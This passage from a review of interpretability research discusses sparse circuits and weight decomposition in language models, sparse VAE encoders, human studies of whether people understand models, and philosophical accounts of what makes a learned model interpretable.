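Most rules for when a weight matters refer only to one token or its neighbours, so they can't express a condition such as being inside an open string, which the string-closing circuit depends on. Even a perfect rule shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. A weight that matters at every opening quotation mark could belong to the unit that detects the mark or to the one that records its type, and the rule would be the same. Deleting weights one at a time can also miss a weight that has a backup. Gao and colleagues found that one layer in their bracket model largely duplicates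 the work of an earlier one, so deleting a single weight there might change little.

### Splitting a dense matrix in two

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for sparse connections in an existing model. It replaces a dense table of weights with the product of two sparse ones, $W\approx AB$. For example, connecting three inputs directly to three outputs, each with a weight of 1, takes nine connections. Adding up the inputs in a single unit and passing the total to each output gives the same result with six. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ define one such intermediate unit, which reads from a few places and writes to a few others.

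The method chooses $A$ and $B$ to reproduce the table's output on a sample of real activations, while limiting the number of non-zero entries. When Yan and colleagues replaced a single table in GPT-2 small, the method needed a few thousand tokens of text, while a transcoder of similar accuracy needed about a million. The resulting circuits also had far fewer edges, and the same was true for a single table in a 27-billion-parameter model.

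They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP tables in GPT-2 small. The small errors added up and the loss was 3.90, but retraining the non-zero entries on 21 million tokens lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights needed 2.9 billion tokens to reach 3.45.

On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two models were about equally good. On the other two, freezing the circuit in the model trained from scratch did little or no harm, so the model did not depend on that circuit for the task. This isn't a fair test of Gao and colleagues' method, because the model trained from scratch kept about one weight in three and had no limit on its activations, and Gao and colleagues found a moderate limit helpful. The split model also only approximates GPT-2, even after the retraining, so anyone studying its circuits has to assume that GPT-2 works the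 same way.

### An encoder with few connections

All these experiments concern language models and image classifiers. A literature search in October 2026 found no VAE whose encoder was trained under a limit on its number of non-zero weights, although one may exist. The search's nearest match, *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (2022), penalises weights in the decoder and in a classifier attached to the latent variables, but leaves the encoder dense. Asperti measured a different kind of sparsity, in which latent variables go unused. The encoder of Chang and colleagues may come closest, since it is a single sum with most of its weights near zero.

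For the squares, a limit of 1 weight in 1,000 would leave the first layer with too few weights to connect to every pixel, so the limit would have to be looser. Suppose 64 of the layer's 256 units each add up the pixels in one column of the image, and another 64 each add up the pixels in one row. That takes 8,192 weights, fewer than 1 in 100, and anyone could tell from them what the units do. Later layers would still have to turn the totals into a position and a size, and the amortisation gap would measure how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

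The limit would also affect which method the encoder learns. Measuring size by counting white pixels takes one connection per pixel. Finding corners takes several connections at every possible corner location, unless units in different places share their weights, as in a convolutional network. A strict limit therefore favours counting. Someone who found a pixel counter in the trained encoder would know how that encoder measures size, but a dense encoder with the same latent variable might still use corners.

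## Are a few factors enough for a person to understand the model or the world?

Researchers who call a network interpretable have usually judged this themselves, from a strip of pictures or a circuit diagram. Two groups instead tested people who had not helped build the models.

### Matching a picture with sliders

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests people's understanding of a model with a puzzle. A participant sees two pictures that a decoder generated from different latent values. Each latent variable of the first picture has a slider, and the participant moves the sliders until the pictures match. On dSprites, a dataset of white hearts, ovals and squares, the match has to reach 90%, and participants may give up after 30 seconds. Someone who knows what each slider does should solve the puzzle more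 often and more quickly.

Fifteen people recruited online tried five puzzles with each of three models: an ordinary autoencoder, a plain VAE and a model whose sliders were the true generative factors. Another 15 people did the same with curves made by adding a wave to a straight line. A later experiment used handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown, with a separate group of 15 people for each model. All the models in the table had five sliders.

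| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
| | Plain VAE | 0.40 | 51% |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| | Plain VAE | 0.40 | 63% |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |
| Digits | Autoencoder | – | 38% |
| | Plain VAE | – | 40% |
| | Beta-TCVAE | – | 62% |
| | Beta-TCVAE trained with digit labels | – | 73% |

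On dSprites and the curves, people did better with the more disentangled models, although the VAE's differences from the other two were only marginally significant. On the digits, the plain VAE was barely better than the autoencoder, so a penalty on information doesn't always help people. The best model for the digits had an extra control, learned from labels, for choosing the digit. Even with the true factors, people didn't solve a quarter of the dSprites puzzles.

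The digit results probably understate the differences, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven puzzles. In the versions with ten sliders, they kept 88% of the people who used the model trained with labels and 42% of those who used the autoencoder. Those who remained solved 71% of their puzzles with the first model and 35% with the autoencoder. If everyone excluded had solved none, the averages would be about 62% and 15%.

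Ross and colleagues also asked some participants to think aloud. One who used the dSprites VAE noticed that two of the sliders moved the shape diagonally, mixing horizontal and vertical position, which the local argument of Rolínek and colleagues does not rule out. The participant recognised the mixture but found it confusing and had to experiment more. People who couldn't work out the sliders at all nudged them while watching the percentage of agreement. One said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation at the same time.

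A second task was closer to the latent traversals that researchers usually publish. Participants saw a picture or curve and had to say whether one latent variable was low, medium or high, using either traversals or sets of examples. This task didn't reliably distinguish the models. With sets of examples, people who saw the curves did better with the autoencoder (81% correct) than with the true factors (65%). Some participants simply looked for the most similar example. One of the true factors was the wave's phase, which is hard to label as low or high because a phase near zero looks almost the same as one near a full turn. So people can answer questions about a traversal correctly without understanding the variable, or get them wrong even though the variable is simple.

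Like traversals, both tasks involve only the decoder, so they don't test whether people understand an encoder.

### When people can see the whole calculation

A reader can see the whole computation of an encoder written as a short sum. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this kind of transparency helps people, using models that predict the prices of New York apartments. One model used two features, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. Another used eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models agreed (with one exception), so that only the presentation differed.

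In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices. One group had no model. The others guessed what a model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions, and those who saw all eight weights were the worst. But on ordinary apartments, those who saw two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

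The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms, more than it adds for the floor area, so it predicts a price that is far too high. People who saw the model's weights could have worked this out, but they corrected the price less than people who didn't see them. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices a tenth as large.

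Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who had just simulated the model accurately may also have stayed close to its prediction. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw a model, and showing the weights then did no harm. In the fourth, showing the weights did harm again, except when a red message pointed out the unusual combination. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it.

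The weights did help the researchers, who could see how much the models added for each bathroom and used this to design the strange apartment. The same information did not help the participants, who were busy pricing apartments rather than looking for errors. The participants were not property experts, and the models were linear, so scientists who study a network for months might do better. Even so, seeing a short, complete calculation did not by itself make people notice when it was wrong.

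### Short formulas without a meaning

Everyone in these experiments knew what a bathroom or a handwritten digit was, but a scientist who extracts a formula from data may not know what its terms describe. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) argues that researchers in this field often confuse sparsity with interpretability. It finds that people use "interpretability" for three properties: that a formula is short, that a person can see how it behaves over a wide range of inputs, and that a person knows which physical process it describes. Of the 16 earlier works it classifies, all relied on shortness, eight also on visible behaviour, and only two on a known process.

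One of their thought experiments concerns the concentration $c$ of a substance in a fluid. Suppose a sparse method finds the equation

$$c_t=-\alpha\,c_x+\beta\,c_{xx}+\gamma\,c-\delta\,|c_x|\,c .$$

Here $c_t$ is how fast the concentration changes over time, $c_x$ is its slope from place to place, $c_{xx}$ is how fast that slope changes, and the Greek letters are fitted constants. The first three terms on the right describe familiar processes in which the fluid carries the substance along, the substance spreads out, and a reaction produces more of it. The last term corresponds to no known process, though its effect is easy to calculate. If $\delta=0.1$, the concentration is 2, and its slope is $3$ or $-3$, the term lowers the concentration by 0.6 per unit of time. But we don't know why a steep slope should make the substance disappear, so we can't tell whether it would still do so in a warmer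 fluid.

The formula for the damped pendulum that SciNet learned to predict is a cosine wave that shrinks over time, with a squared frequency of $\kappa/m-b^2/4m^2$. It looks more complicated than the unfamiliar term, but it can be derived from Newton's second law with two forces, one that pulls the pendulum back (set by $\kappa$) and one that resists its motion (set by $b$). The derivation also covers cases that nobody has observed. When $b^2$ exceeds $4\kappa m$, the squared frequency becomes negative, and the pendulum returns slowly to the middle without swinging. With $m=1$ and $\kappa=5$, this happens once $b$ is above about 4.5. SciNet's training data had $b$ between 0.5 and 1, so a short formula fitted to them could be accurate throughout that range but wrong for heavy damping.

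Rowan and Doostan call a learned model interpretable if a scientist can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills an empirical gap in a theory derived from them. Their example is Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were short and accurate, although Kepler didn't know why they held. About 70 years later, Newton derived them from his mechanics and the law of gravity. By this definition, the laws became interpretable only then, although the formulas hadn't changed. Sparsity still has some value, because scientists are more likely to later derive a short formula than a deep network.

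Under this definition, the most important discoveries would not be interpretable, because nobody can derive a fundamental new principle from something deeper. Rowan and Doostan accept this awkward consequence.

Rowan and Doostan's definition of interpretability also seems too generous in one respect. Engineers use the strain energy density to describe how much energy a material stores when it deforms. Rowan and Doostan consider this function interpretable even if a large dense network computes it, because its place in the theory is clear. We would then know what the output stands for, but we couldn't see from the weights how the energy depends on the deformation. Their definition concerns how a model connects to the world, so a model can meet it even if we understand none of the steps in its computation.

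### What a network learned and how it learned it

We may not know how training shaped a network, or what the network has learned about its data. Studying one need not reveal the other.

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer of a small network held during training. The layers first gained information about the correct answer and then lost information about the input, though later work found that this depends on the kind of unit. The inputs were artificial patterns of points, and many other patterns would have worked equally well, so the experiment was informative about how the network learned but not about any real data.

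A year later, the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek did the reverse. Their network had to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle from ordinary ones. They reweighted the data so that one physical quantity had a flat distribution, which made it useless for telling the two kinds apart, and checked how much worse the network became. For one version of the particle, flattening the mass left the network unable to separate them. For another, it could still partly separate them until the researchers also flattened a quantity related to the particles' directions. They learned what the network used without examining its training or weights.

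Neither experiment shows how a trained network computes its output. Suppose a similar test showed that the squares encoder relies on the number of white pixels. One encoder might count the white pixels in each column and then add up the columns, while another might start with the rows. Both have learned the same thing about the squares, and even with a complete record of how each was trained, we might not know which steps it uses. We could tell the two encoders apart by tracing activations or reading sparse weights.

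### Features that nobody has named

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek could test for mass because physicists already had the concept. In 2014, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson also relied on known concepts to recognise what their deep network had learned from simulated collisions. Older methods did much better when they were also given quantities that physicists had worked out by hand, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed, but the deep network improved only a little. They concluded that the network had discovered the information in these quantities for itself.

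A network trained without labels might rely on a feature that humans have no concept for. Farina, Nakai and Shih (2020) studied the use of autoencoders to find new particles. An autoencoder that has learned to compress and reconstruct ordinary collisions generally reconstructs unusual ones badly, so a large error can signal something new. But the error doesn't show what is unusual about the collision. If the cause were an unknown kind of particle, physicists might have to develop new concepts to describe it, which can take a long time. Michael Faraday introduced lines of magnetic force to make sense of his experiments, and it took about two decades to develop the idea fully.

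The problem would be most serious if an unlabelled network revealed something unexpected that only a new basic theory could explain. Most uses of a VAE are nothing like this. In the cold-atom experiment, for example, physicists had a theory to compare with the single latent variable.

A bottleneck leaves fewer variables to name, but people still have to work out what each one means. Chen and colleagues found four variables for the double pendulum and could loosely match only two of them to known quantities. Physicists understand double pendulums, so missing concepts can't explain the difficulty. The variables were probably mixtures of familiar ones. Before concluding that a latent variable nobody can name is something new, a researcher therefore has to rule out a mixture, and identifiability helps with this. People can sometimes name a mixture, as the participant with the diagonal sliders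 did, but only if it is a simple combination of things they already recognise.

### The link between a model and the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a network is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about, rather than the model's hidden workings. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

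Her simplest example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square. After enough moves, the board is segregated, although the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. The lesson is the same whether a person or a computer moves the coins, and whichever route any particular coin takes. The model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. Showing that they do so in real cities requires evidence about why people move, and limited evidence of this kind came only many years later.

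Sullivan applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people. Its designers tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, and it raised predictive accuracy by 15%. One of them admitted they didn't know how such models work. According to Sullivan, the network still helps us understand how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past records. It doesn't explain why a particular patient develops schizophrenia, and reading its weights wouldn't change that. For that, doctors would need evidence that the features it uses are connected with the disease and don't just happen to accompany it in these records.

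She accepts that we need to know something about the model. Schelling's simulation could hardly explain segregation if we knew only its inputs and outputs. She also mentions a classifier that seemed to tell dogs from wolves but may have relied on the snow in the background. Researchers can detect such problems by checking which parts of an image affect the answer.

This concession weakens her contrast between the link and the hidden workings. We know the rule for moving in Schelling's model, so we know what to ask real families. But we would have to find out which features Deep Patient relies on before we could look for evidence about them. Establishing the link therefore requires some knowledge of what the network has learned.

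Understanding the world through a model usually doesn't require knowing the model's individual steps, and Sullivan's argument for this is convincing. If an encoder measures size by counting white pixels, nothing we want to know about squares depends on whether it starts with the rows or the columns. Similarly, we can use mechanics to connect SciNet's latent variables to a pendulum without reading the network's weights.

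### Constraints that give hidden numbers a meaning

In the pendulum formula, $b$ stands for damping even before anyone has measured it. The weights of an ordinary network have no assigned meaning before training, and people usually interpret the network through its inputs and outputs. A constraint taken from theory can give some of the hidden numbers a meaning before training starts.

The graph network of Cranmer and colleagues, for example, adds up the messages from separate particles because forces add up. If its predictions are right and its messages are short enough, each message must therefore be a linear transformation of the force. This gives us a reason to read the messages as forces that doesn't depend on noticing a correlation afterwards.

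The reason is only as good as the theory behind the constraint. If three particles affected one another in a way that didn't split into pairs, the network would still produce messages and might predict fairly well, but calling those messages forces would be a mistake. The names of anchor features help to identify a factor, but they can similarly suggest the wrong one if the laboratory's equipment affects every measurement.

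The KL term in a VAE helps much less, because it penalizes information in the same way whether the data are faces, pendulums or apartment prices. SciNet's model of the planets falls between these cases, since its steady update rule excluded some descriptions of the planets but not mixtures of their angles. We learn more about a hidden number from a constraint that excludes more alternatives.

### Prediction, explanation and unfamiliar inputs

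The hidden steps matter least when the network predicts on inputs like its training data, because a test on fresh examples is enough to show its accuracy. People who priced ordinary apartments would have been better off copying the model, even when they couldn't see inside it.

A dense decoder in a VAE is a greater obstacle to explaining the world than a dense encoder. For a pendulum, the encoder computes a damping factor from a series of positions. Nothing in the pendulum does this, so a dense encoder is little obstacle to explaining it, as long as the encoder's outputs are accurate for the data in question. The decoder turns the damping factor into positions, which is the same direction as the physical process, where friction makes the swings die away. If we could read the decoder's steps, they might describe that process. This is one reason why the force laws that Cranmer and colleagues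 extracted explain more than plots of SciNet's latent variables.

The encoder's steps matter much more when someone has to decide whether to trust it on unfamiliar inputs. The two bar encoders agree on every clean image, so testing them on clean images can't show which would be less accurate on an image with a stray pixel. Someone who knew their steps could predict this, just as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted which apartments the price models would get wrong.

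But their participants had the same weights in front of them and did worse. It would make sense for specialists to search a model for likely errors before anyone relies on it, and for the software to warn users about unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest such warnings, and also suggest having people make their own estimate before they see the model's. Gao and colleagues did this kind of search when they used a sparse circuit to predict that their model would close long lists wrongly. Nobody can read a million dense weights this way, so for most encoders people can only try the unusual inputs they think of.
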